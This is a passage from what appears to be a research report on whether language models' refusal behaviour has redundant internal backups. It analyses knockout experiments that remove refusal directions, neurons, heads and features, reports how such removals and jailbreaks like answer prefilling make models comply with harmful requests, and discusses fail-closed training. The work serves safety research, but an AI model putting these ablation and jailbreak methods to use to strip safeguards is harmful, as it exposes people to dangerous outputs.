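The experiment also needs controls, because a fine-tuned model might be more fragile in general, so that any damage would stop it from refusing. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) shows how to check for this. It disabled the attention heads and neurons thought to carry a harm signal to the heads that produce refusals, then disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons, averaging over ten draws. If random damage stopped refusal as effectively as targeted damage, the result would be weak evidence about any particular pathway.

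The same knockout procedure may also change a component's signal by different amounts in the original and fine-tuned models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each knockout as a dose on a scale where 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Common ways of disabling a component give different doses, depending on the data. If fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, a knockout that removes the signal in the original might only weaken it in the fine-tuned model, or might reverse it. Researchers would need to measure the dose in each model.

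*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) comes close to the required design. It applied one kind of knockout, the removal of refusal directions, to several checkpoints (saved versions) of a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The checkpoints differed in the safety measures used during pre-training, so the study compared ways of building safety in. The decisive experiment would instead compare a finished model with the same model after a customer has modified it.

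A positive result would still not show what fine-tuning had done. The toy model treats pathways as switches, but in a transformer they add numbers to a shared residual stream. The model starts to refuse when its refusal score exceeds its compliance score, and the difference is its *refusal margin*. Suppose that A adds 1.5 to the refusal score, B adds 1.2, and the compliance score is 1. Either pathway alone is then enough to produce a refusal. If fine-tuning raises the compliance score to 1.3 without changing either pathway, A still produces a refusal alone or with B, but B alone no longer does.

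The model has lost its functional redundancy although both pathways work as before. The knockout would reveal the loss, but researchers would be wrong to report that fine-tuning had "destroyed the backup." To tell whether it had, they would have to measure what each pathway contributes as well as whether the model refuses. The difference also matters for repair, since lowering the compliance score would restore redundancy in this example without rebuilding B.

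### Systematic failures

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods from hardware safety don't suit AI. Those methods assume that parts fail at random, at rates engineers have measured. Software fails systematically, because a design flaw causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, and only a design change will remove the flaw. Machine learning makes the problem worse, in Khlaaf's view, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

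Littlewood and colleagues had already answered part of this by pointing out that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when failures happen. A program may fail on the same inputs every time, but its operators don't know which inputs are coming, so they still need probabilities. Similarly, the starting weights, data and settings of a fine-tuning run largely determine whether the run destroys a pathway, but the customer doesn't know the outcome beforehand.

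This reply justifies talking about the probability of losing a pathway, but it doesn't supply a number, and Khlaaf's objection still holds on that point. A manufacturer can test a thousand identical valves and publish a failure rate, whereas fine-tuning jobs differ in their data, settings and starting models. The objection doesn't affect the masking argument, which doesn't use a failure rate.

### Pathways that nobody designed

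An engineer can find both valves on a drawing, but a language model has no such drawing of its pathways, and there may be no single correct way to divide its computation into them.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for small sets of neurons that could produce refusals by themselves. It found such sets in three base models, with each set using less than 1% of the model's parameters. Repeated searches on a single checkpoint of Llama-3-8B found different sets that could each produce refusals but overlapped by only 26% on average. The paper concludes that the model implements refusal redundantly.

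That conclusion needs care, because removing one set from the base models stopped nearly all refusals, and a working backup would have prevented that. The search method made this result likely because it selected neurons whose removal would make the rest of the model comply. The overlapping sets may be different descriptions of one mechanism. If so, counting them would greatly overstate how many backups the model has.

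Yu and colleagues also tracked these sets through safety training, starting each search from the previous result. The overlap between one checkpoint's set and the next fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. A list of pathways compiled before fine-tuning may therefore be out of date afterwards. In the decisive experiment, researchers should search for pathways again in the fine-tuned model and test both lists on both models.

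Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, don't need a complete list of mechanisms to begin. They start from one known mechanism and look for whatever takes over when it is disabled. They prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. Their method therefore disables each candidate twice, once with the main mechanism working and once without it, and ranks candidates by how much larger the effect is in the second case.

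They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model in which other researchers had already identified a mechanism with backups. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink, the model predicts "Mary." Removing the three attention heads most directly responsible reduces its preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. The method scored 0.94 at identifying those eight, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

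Naming the right person is a much narrower task than recognizing every kind of harmful request, so this success may not extend to refusal. Even a good search can miss backups, so it can't prove that there are none left to find. But if the same knockout leaves refusal intact before fine-tuning and abolishes it afterwards, the model has lost redundancy, even if nobody can name the component that used to take over.

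### One update can reach every pathway

Two valves in a plant are separate, so a fault in one usually doesn't affect the other. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network at once, so it might damage every pathway together. The pathways may also meet before the output. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that after benign fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but a signal for compliance rose earlier and further. Replacing activations changed the outcome most when it was done in the final layer. Having many upstream pathways would help little if they all depended on a late step that fine-tuning had disturbed.

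This objection weakens the case for redundancy more than the case for hidden loss. If one update disables every pathway, the model stops refusing and any clean test will catch it. A hidden loss requires damage that is uneven across pathways, or just large enough that one pathway can no longer produce refusals alone. How often this happens depends on the share of damaging fine-tunes that disable every pathway, the counterpart of the engineers' beta factor. If that share is close to 1, hidden losses are rare and backups give little protection against fine-tuning. Backups help a great deal when it is close to 0, but they can then be lost without anyone noticing.

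### The same worry about whole safety techniques

AI developers also hope that if they combine several imperfect safety techniques, some will work when others fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

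Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including sudden jumps in ability, models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce.

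Other combinations, such as *debate* with *representation engineering*, look more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations directly. Dung and Mai list only one condition that would defeat both, which is that a model generalizes dangerously from its safety training.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument, not measurement. A count of shared weaknesses does not give a correlation, since one likely weakness can matter more than five unlikely ones. Their comparison is useful mainly as a warning against multiplying failure rates before checking what could defeat several protections at once. That warning applies equally to two pathways in one network.

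### What carries over and what doesn't

The logic of masking applies fully to a trained network. It doesn't depend on whether an engineer installed the two pathways or training produced them, or on why one of them failed.

Other researchers have also borrowed from safety engineering, but they have mostly measured behavior from outside the model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make an agent's tools time out or return errors, then divide its success rate under those faults by its normal success rate. Because these faults occur in the agent's surroundings, the test wouldn't isolate a pathway inside the model. Researchers could, however, use the same ratio for knockouts. In the toy model, the ratio with A disabled would fall from 0.95 to 0.

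Hardware failure-rate formulas don't apply to trained networks because they need a roughly constant rate λ, and nothing suggests that each training step carries a fixed risk. Cao and colleagues trained all 138 of their models for the same number of steps, yet refusal weakened markedly in some and not in others. The starting model also matters. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes four models made safer with a new training method. All four lost that safety after fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations. One went from 0.08 to 0.91 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while the conventionally trained Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. These losses were visible, but there is no reason to expect hidden losses to be more regular.

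An assumption that joint failures are rare is also hard to confirm. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence between programs at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need. Refusal is easier to study, because models miss harmful requests often enough to count. But the results would apply only to the model, requests and type of fine-tuning tested.

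Plant engineers use failure rates to decide how long they can wait between proof tests. Without such a rate, a developer can't calculate how many rounds of fine-tuning a model can safely undergo before the next knockout test. The cautious choice is to run the test after every round.

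## Knockout experiments on released models

Researchers can test whether a released model's safety behavior is redundant by disabling parts of the model and checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. This matters because fine-tuning can only remove redundancy that the model already has. The results seem to conflict. Some models still refuse after losing dozens of the neurons most involved in refusal, but many start to comply after losing a single direction in their activations.

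### Self-repair

The first evidence of backups came from tasks unrelated to safety. As the previous section described, GPT-2 small has eight attention heads that compensate when researchers remove the three most responsible for naming the right person. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a model with seven billion parameters. When they disabled an attention layer while the model was recalling a fact, a later layer often contributed more to the right answer. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network during training.

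Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in several model families and tested the models on ordinary text. The rest of the network usually compensated, but only partly and erratically. On some prompts it restored little of what the head had contributed, and on others it overcompensated.

Some of this compensation involved no backup. Just before a model chooses a token, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular contributions with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Dividing by 5 leaves the second contribution at 0.8. If a researcher knocks out the first, the total length is 4, and the second contribution comes out at 1, a quarter larger than before, even though no other component took over the first one's role. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could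 make up for as much as 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, depended on a single direction in the model's activations. When they removed this direction, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

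The direction is load-bearing in this report's sense. If these models had another route to refusal that didn't need the direction, it should have taken over after the knockout, but for ordinary harmful requests it mostly didn't. This is the strongest reason to doubt that released models have much redundancy.

General damage doesn't explain the result, because the models still did well on most other tests. One exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that the same knockout lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8. They reduced this side effect by starting from a random direction and adjusting it until it controlled refusal while changing the model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found their direction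 by averaging activations. Removing the adjusted direction lowered the score to 51.4.

### Refusal cones

A search like this can also look for more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They chose N perpendicular arrows, b₁ to b_N, and considered every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

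The region between two perpendicular arrows is a quarter of a plane, and the region between more than two is a many-sided cone. The researchers adjusted the arrows until directions throughout the cone behaved as refusal directions, then checked this by removing 256 randomly chosen directions in the cone, one at a time.

They found such cones, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the larger cones, removing a sampled direction was more likely to have little effect, though this happened less in bigger models. The researchers suggest that this is because bigger models have larger residual streams. The stream has 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest one tested.

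Removing one well-chosen direction from a five-dimensional cone makes the model answer many of the requests it used to refuse. This suggests that the other four dimensions aren't backups, since backups would have kept the model refusing. The dimensions seem more like parts in series in a plant, such as a sensor and the valve it controls. The failure of any one such part stops the system, so adding more of them makes the system less reliable.

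### Why perpendicular directions can depend on each other

The arrows that define a cone are perpendicular, which might suggest that they belong to separate mechanisms. At any one layer, removing one does leave the other alone. If r and v are perpendicular unit arrows, then

rᵀ(x − v vᵀx) = rᵀx

so the activation x extends just as far along r as before. But later layers read the altered activation and may respond by writing a different amount along r.

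A two-dimensional example shows how knocking out one direction can weaken the activation along a perpendicular one. Let the directions be r = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and let the activation be x = (1, 3). Suppose the next layer subtracts 1 from the second number and, if the result is positive, adds it to the first. It adds 2, so the extent along r rises from 1 to 3. If a researcher removes v first, x becomes (1, 0), the next layer adds nothing, and the extent along r stays at 1. Knocking out v has reduced the final extent along r by two thirds.

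In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one. On 128 harmful instructions, they removed each direction in turn and tracked the other through the layers. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Write x⁽ˡ⁾ for the activation at layer l in a normal run, and x⁽ˡ⁾₋μ for the activation at the same layer when the direction μ is removed throughout. Two directions λ and μ are independent if, at every layer considered,

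cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾₋μ, λ) and cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾₋λ, μ)

The cosine measures how closely the activation lines up with a direction. The condition requires that removing either direction leaves the activation's alignment with the other unchanged throughout the network. The researchers penalized any difference during the search, so the directions they found satisfy the condition approximately.

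Each model has several directions that affect refusal, though each new one had less effect than those before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together led to more harmful answers, and removing four or more produced more harmful answers than removing the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar increase. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

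The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that any of the mechanisms is a backup. Two directions that don't alter each other could each supply part of the refusal margin, so that the model needs both to refuse. Gemma 2 2B gave more harmful answers as more directions were removed, which shows that it still refused some requests after losing the first, so not all of its refusals depended on that direction. The researchers also note that they trained all the directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

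### Features that switch on after a knockout

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* provides more direct evidence of self-repair in refusal. The study used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, has its own direction, and researchers can set a feature to zero and let the model continue.

For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the researchers assembled sets of features whose removal led the model to give a harmful answer. Of 861 harmful requests, the knockouts worked on about 600 (70%) in Llama and 280 (33%) in Gemma. Many of the features in these sets, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, had been inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the researchers removed only the active features, the knockouts worked on just 372 requests in Llama and 103 in Gemma.

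Setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already at zero, so the inactive features must have switched on once the others were removed, as backups would. On roughly 230 requests in Llama and 180 in Gemma, they seem to have determined whether the model gave a harmful answer.

"No harmful answer" includes incoherent text as well as refusals, so these numbers may overstate how many refusals the backups preserved. Both the active features and their replacements came from a search that began with features close to the refusal direction, so they may back each other up without giving the model any way to refuse that avoids that direction.

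### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Neurons are easier to pin down than features, because they are physical parts of the network and don't depend on how someone trained a dictionary. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons behind refusal in Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 of them. They ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with small changes that made the topic harder for the model to recognize. They then scored each neuron n by

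Iₙ = cₙ × Δaₙ

Here Δaₙ is the change in the neuron's activity between the two runs, and cₙ is how much each unit of its activity adds to the refusal margin. A neuron gets a large score only if it responds to the harmful topic and affects the choice between refusing and complying.

The 50 neurons with the largest scores all lay in the last fifth of the network. Disabling them cut the refusal margin by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Disabling 50 random neurons in the same layers changed the margin by 0.2%. The researchers also gave the top-scoring neurons the activity they have on harmful prompts while the model read six harmless ones, and the model refused all six.

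Knocking out these neurons mostly did not make the model dangerous. It changed the form of about 80% of the responses to 520 harmful requests. In 296 cases the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning. When asked about hacking, for example, it no longer said it was unable to assist, but explained that hacking is illegal and can have severe legal consequences. Only three responses counted as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. The warnings persisted even after the researchers disabled 500 neurons. They think the warnings come from pre-training and that later training added the stock refusals.

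If that is right, Qwen3-4B has some unplanned functional redundancy. When the pathway that produces the standard refusal fails, another still keeps the model from helping. Counting standard refusals would therefore suggest a severe safety failure here, even though a test of harmful compliance would show almost no change.

The count of three harmful answers out of 520 is probably too low. Another 96 responses were classed as "unclear," including the opening of an article titled "The Climate Change Myth." In a separate check, Liu and colleagues disabled 50 neurons and tested 14 prompts that the model had originally refused. They counted 12 of the responses as compliance, a much higher rate than 3 out of 520. They checked only the first 60 tokens of each of these responses and may have counted warnings as compliance, but the difference is large enough that neither figure should be taken as the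 true rate.

The results also vary greatly between models. Disabling 50 neurons lowered the refusal margin by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to an extra rescaling step in that model's layers, and refusal there may depend on attention heads, which their method doesn't examine. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemma-2-9B has many backups. They cite work on Llama 2 by Zhou and colleagues in which disabling one attention head raised harmful compliance from 4% to 64%, so at least one released model relied heavily on a single head to refuse harmful requests.

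In another experiment, the researchers looked at the first four tokens of a response. For each position, they found a group of neurons that influenced the choice of token, and the four groups hardly overlapped. In a Qwen model, disabling any one group produced compliance on at most 6 of 16 prompts, while disabling all four produced it on 15. This would be expected if the model can recover at the second or third token after a bad start. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, disabling one of the groups produced compliance on 14 prompts, while disabling all four produced it on only one. This suggests that a larger knockout doesn't always remove more refusal, though 16 prompts are too few for firm conclusions.

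### Heads that detect harm

*From Detection to Refusal* divides refusal into stages. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as requests for instructions to make a bomb and to make a model. Some attention heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attended to the word that made the request harmful. Other heads wrote a refusal signal during the response, and a set of neurons carried the signal between the two groups.

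The team disabled up to 5% of the attention heads or 3% of the neurons in each of six models, starting with the detection heads and safety neurons. The refusal heads' signal dropped sharply but hardly changed in the random controls. However, this signal is internal to the model, and a model with a wide margin could keep refusing after losing much of it.

The researchers then used *activation patching*, which copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. In forward patching, they ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced the detection heads' output with their output on the harmless twin. In backward patching, they did the reverse, inserting the heads' output on the harmful prompt into a run on the harmless one. Each time, they measured how much of the gap between the two runs the swap accounted for.

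Comparing the two numbers can show how a network combines its inputs. For example, a researcher might patch only the first of two equally strong detectors that feed the same refusal signal.

| How the signal depends on the detectors | Forward patching | Backward patching |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector is enough | 0% | 100% |
| Each detector adds half | 50% | 50% |
| Both detectors are needed | 100% | 0% |

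If either of two detectors can produce the full signal alone, silencing the first has no effect because the second still works, but activating the first produces the full signal. Backups therefore make the backward number, which measures the effect of activating a detector, larger than the forward number, which measures the effect of silencing it.

In five of the six models, forward patching accounted for 20% to 35% of the gap and backward patching for 39% to 71%. In Llama 3, the numbers were 0.7% and 18%. Backward patching accounted for more in every model, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 in the first five. This suggests that the models detect harm in more than one place and that the known detection heads have partial backups. The researchers don't draw that conclusion, and the difference could have another cause. If the refusal signal levels off once it is strong, a small loss of input will hardly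 reduce it, whether or not the model has a second detector.

The researchers conclude that the components are "not redundant" because disabling them made the models much less safe. In Llama 3, removing the top 1% cut the share of safe responses from 75% to 2%. But they measured this only while attacking the models with adversarial text, which itself weakens the refusal signal, so a component could appear essential because the attack had already weakened its backup. They also removed detection heads and refusal heads together, which would have disabled several detectors and whatever they fed into. Testing for redundancy in normal use would require repeating the experiment with requests that contain no adversarial text.

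### Different mechanisms for different requests

A model may also have separate refusal mechanisms for different kinds of request. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared how Gemma-2-9B refuses requests for harmful content and questions about its hidden instructions. The model initially refused every request of both kinds. Removing 250 features associated with harmful content reduced refusal of harmful requests to 55% but left refusal of questions about hidden instructions at 100%. Removing 250 features associated with questions about the model itself reduced refusal of those questions to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%.

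Khindkar and Povarova asked whether these were two complete circuits or two detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism. They repeated the knockouts at an early, a middle and a late layer and scored compliance from 0 to 5. Knocking out the harmful-content features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 in the early layer, 0.85 in the middle layer and 0.75 in the late layer. Knocking out the other set had a small effect on its own kind of question at all three layers. They take these different patterns across layers as evidence for two circuits.

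One of their results fits the alternative at least as well. Removing the harmful-content features in the late layer also raised compliance with questions about the model itself, by 0.65. This shouldn't happen if each kind of refusal has its own circuit from start to finish, but it would happen if two detectors feed a shared late stage. Neither explanation is secure, because there were only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 1.35.

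Even if there are two circuits, they handle different requests, so neither is a backup for the other.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven kinds of refusal in three models. The researchers found a direction for each kind, and most pairs were far from parallel. Yet adding any one of them made the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The effects differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. A direction taken from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, while a direction taken from dangerous requests made it talk about harm.

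Removing the directions had less uniform effects. Of the 33 single-direction knockouts, 30 changed fewer than 40% of the models' original refusals. In Gemma, none of the eleven changed more than 14.1%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of request changed 70% to 87%. The researchers infer that the different refusals have a common core, which a direction estimated from one kind of request captures poorly.

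Their own results on safety refusals are hard to reconcile with this. In the test described in the opening section, removing the safety direction ended nearly all refusals of harmful requests. On the pooled requests, removing it changed only 2% to 14%, although six of the eleven categories concern safety or content policy. Whether removing one direction ends refusal evidently depends on how researchers estimate that direction and which requests they test.

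### When a knockout misleads

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. If a head normally supplies half of a refusal signal and other heads immediately replace it when it is knocked out, the head will appear to do nothing. Removing components together, as in the experiment with inactive features, avoids this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a thousand components already form nearly half a million pairs.

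Incoherent output can make a knockout seem to damage safety more or less than it did. After Liu and colleagues disabled 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, all 12 refusals they were tracking disappeared, but about half of the responses had degenerated, and one contained the string "stalkersrepresentonline." Software that looks for refusal phrases could count such text as lost refusal. A classifier that looks for harmful content makes the opposite mistake. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* notes that Llama Guard 2, which labels responses as safe or unsafe, had labeled incoherent responses as safe, which would make a knockout seem to have left safety intact.

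Phrase counts can mislead even when the responses are fluent. When Khindkar and Povarova removed the features for questions about the model itself, the refusal rate measured by a phrase counter fell from 100% to 35%. When a language model scored the same responses, compliance rose by only 0.20 on the five-point scale, with an interval that included zero. Most of the missing refusals had become evasions. As with the warnings from Qwen3-4B, the model's wording had changed far more than what it would disclose.

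### Several detectors, one output

A released model may recognize harm in several partly independent ways, all of which feed into a single late mechanism that produces the refusal. It would then be like a plant with several sensors but only one shutdown valve. This would explain most of these results, but it is an inference from the evidence above, and no experiment has yet tested it directly.

Suppose three detectors each add 2 to the activation along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 3. Normally the total is 6. If one detector fails, the total is 4 and the model still refuses. If two fail, it is 2 and the model complies. Removing the direction brings the total to 0 however many detectors are working, so the model complies. The detectors are therefore redundant, but the direction they share is a single point of failure, and researchers who tested only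 one or the other would reach different conclusions about whether the model is redundant.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest support, covering 18 chat models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters and the base models they were made from. In all of these models, information about harm was easier to read from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, especially in early layers. The push toward refusal came mainly from MLPs near the end. In the typical chat model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution to refusal.

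Disturbing attention in earlier layers also shifted the final balance between refusing and complying. Restoring the later MLPs to their normal output undid much of this shift, and substantially more than restoring the later attention outputs did. The effect of the early layers must therefore pass largely through the late MLPs. In the six models that can reason at length before answering, the push toward refusal stayed weak during the reasoning and rose sharply just before the first word of the answer. The output stage is therefore limited to a short span of time as well as a small range of layers.

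Two smaller findings are consistent with this. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes work by Lee and colleagues, who traced features earlier in the model that activate the refusal direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke one model's refusal direction into features and identified a single feature that produces the opening token of a refusal. Another feature was active in 97% of refusals and seemed to represent apology, but strengthening it never made the model apologize. The researchers thoroughly tested the causal role of only the first feature, and their dictionary of features captured just half of the variation in the activations, so other features may also matter.

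The results from Qwen3-4B fit this explanation less well. The model still gave warnings after the neurons behind its stock refusal were knocked out, which suggests it has a second output, or at least a second way of not helping. Wollschläger's independent directions also fit the explanation poorly, though they could be separate detectors that converge only at the end.

Alternatively, the refusal direction may blend the outputs of several independent mechanisms, because it is an average over many prompts. Removing it would then damage all of them at once. Khindkar and Povarova's measurements are consistent with this explanation. Their averaged direction overlapped with both the direction for harmful content (cosine 0.68) and the one for questions about the model (cosine 0.24).

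This difference affects how much a hidden loss raises the risk. In a plant, the failure probabilities of parts in series roughly add up. With the figures from the engineering example, a pair of sensors has a probability of failure on demand of 5.3×10⁻⁴ and a single valve has one of 8.8×10⁻³, for a total of 9.3×10⁻³, almost all of it from the valve. If one sensor fails unnoticed, the total rises to about 1.8×10⁻². The hidden loss therefore doubles the risk, compared with a 16-fold increase when there were two complete, separate channels.

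By analogy, if released models have several detectors and one shared output, fine-tuning could remove a detector without changing the score on a clean test, but serious damage to the output would show up immediately. Today's models could then have hidden losses, but these would mostly reduce the number of ways a model can detect harm. If the rival explanation is right, hidden losses may also include whole pathways.

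### How to test the explanation

A first experiment would disable a model's detectors one at a time, then in pairs, then all together, while recording its responses and its activation along the refusal direction in late layers. If the detectors back each other up, disabling one should barely change the responses or the activation, but disabling all of them should reduce both refusals and activation. The experiment would need plain requests, random knockouts of equal size for comparison, and judges who read entire responses.

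That would show that the detectors are redundant, but not that they share an output. To test for a shared output, the researchers could disable all the known detectors and then restore only the late activation along the refusal direction to its usual value. If the model refused again, that activation would be enough to cause refusal, whichever detector normally produces it. They could also leave every detector working and remove the direction only in the late layers. If the detectors share an output, the model should still represent the request as harmful but answer it anyway.

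The explanation would fail for any model that kept refusing after this last knockout, if the components responsible for the refusal wrote nothing along the removed direction. Such a model seems possible, since Coalson and Hong's specially trained Llama kept refusing with ten features removed.

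## Models trained to have independent backups

Researchers can trust a knockout test more if they have tried it on a model whose backups they already know about. When a knockout ends refusal in a released model, the model may have had no backup, or the knockout may have been so crude that it destroyed the backup too. Several groups have trained models to keep refusing after they lose part of their refusal machinery. The most useful of these models for checking the tests is the Llama3-8B from the opening section, which Coalson and Hong trained by a method they call *fail-closed alignment*. A fail-closed device blocks by default when something breaks, like a gas valve that shuts when it loses power.

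### Ten rounds of removal and retraining

Each round begins with a search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model. Coalson and Hong start with the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then adjust it with the optimization method that Wollschläger's team used to find refusal cones. They reject a candidate if it lies almost entirely within the space spanned by the earlier directions. This test is lenient, because a direction of length 1 passes if as little as a hundred-thousandth of its length lies outside that space. Finding ten directions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has ten separate mechanisms.

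Next they remove this direction and all earlier ones, r₁ to r_k after round k, with the projection operator from the opening section:

h′ = h − Q_k Q_kᵀ h

The columns of Q_k have to be perpendicular because the directions themselves may overlap. Take r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3). Subtracting the part of h along each direction separately gives (−1.2, −0.6, 3), which still has components in the space spanned by r₁ and r₂. Applying the operator to h gives (0, 0, 3), which has no component in that space.

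Finally they retrain the model with two losses. The safety loss applies to 5,000 harmful requests x, each paired with a refusal y that the original model wrote:

L_safe = −Σₜ log f_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; r₁ … r_k removed)

Here f_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the next token. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to every token of the refusal while the operator is active at every layer and token. Training can reduce the loss only by making the model refuse by some means outside the removed space.

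The utility loss applies to 4,700 harmless requests, with nothing removed:

L_util = Σₜ KL(f_θ₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ f_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the retrained model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, f_θ₀, and is zero if they are identical. Training minimizes the average of L_safe plus λ times the average of L_util, with λ = 1. When Coalson and Hong set λ to 0 on Gemma2-2B, the model answered only 41% of harmless requests, so the utility loss keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

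### Two models with the same clean score

The comparison model from the opening section (the "latest-only" model) went through the same ten rounds as the other (the "cumulative" model), except that each round removed only the latest direction. With no directions removed, neither model answered any of the 200 harmful requests. When all ten of each model's own directions were removed, the cumulative model answered 1% of the requests and the latest-only model answered 97%.

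Neither model failed on any of its 200 requests in the clean test, so each one's true failure rate on such requests is probably below 2%. Their rates therefore probably differ by no more than about 2 percentage points on these requests, but by 96 points under the knockout. A longer clean test would only make the first estimate more precise.

Counting the directions that can cause refusal would have been nearly as misleading. In both models, five of the ten directions cut compliance with harmless requests below 80% when Coalson and Hong added them. Three directions in the cumulative model and one in the latest-only model cut it below 10%. The latest-only model had several ways to trigger a refusal, but they weren't independent. Its compliance with harmful requests rose steadily as the researchers removed its directions one by one, so a test that stopped after the first one or two would have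 shown a much smaller gap.

The number of removed directions can't explain the collapse, since both models lost ten. Random damage is also unlikely to explain it. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. But in the 1.7B version, random removals raised harmful compliance from 22% to 45%, so knockout tests on small models need random removals as a control.

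The cumulative model's 1% is partly expected, because the tenth round trained it to refuse with those same ten directions removed. The result does show that the training carried over to new requests. Searching the finished model for a new weakness is a harder test. When Coalson and Hong did this, removing a single newly optimized direction raised harmful compliance to 17%, compared with 93% in the original Llama3-8B. That one direction did more damage than the ten old ones together, which supports the advice to search a model again after modifying it.

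### What still refuses when ten directions are gone

Directions 1 to 5 are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, while directions 6 to 10 are almost inactive on both. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds pushed refusal into nonlinear forms that a search for straight directions can't capture. If so, the big knockout removed about five working directions. The refusals that remained show that the model has a backup, but nobody has identified what it consists of.

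The model's pathways also share weaknesses. Coalson and Hong measured how far jailbreaks reduced the activity of the first five directions. GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of odd tokens to the request, reduced all five by 10% to 15%. Two other attacks reduced the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. A single prompt therefore weakened all five at once, which looks like a mild common-cause failure, although Coalson and Hong emphasize that some directions always stayed active.

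A more serious weakness appears when an attacker writes the start of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is how to," and lets the model continue. The cumulative Llama then complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of harmful requests, even when the attacker supplied only five tokens. Its backups apparently all act at the start of an answer, so an attacker who gets past that point avoids them all. Three of the other models trained by the same method complied with at most 5.5% of harmful requests under this attack.

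### Results across five models

Coalson and Hong tested the method against six jailbreaks. They also used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, to see whether the models became too cautious.

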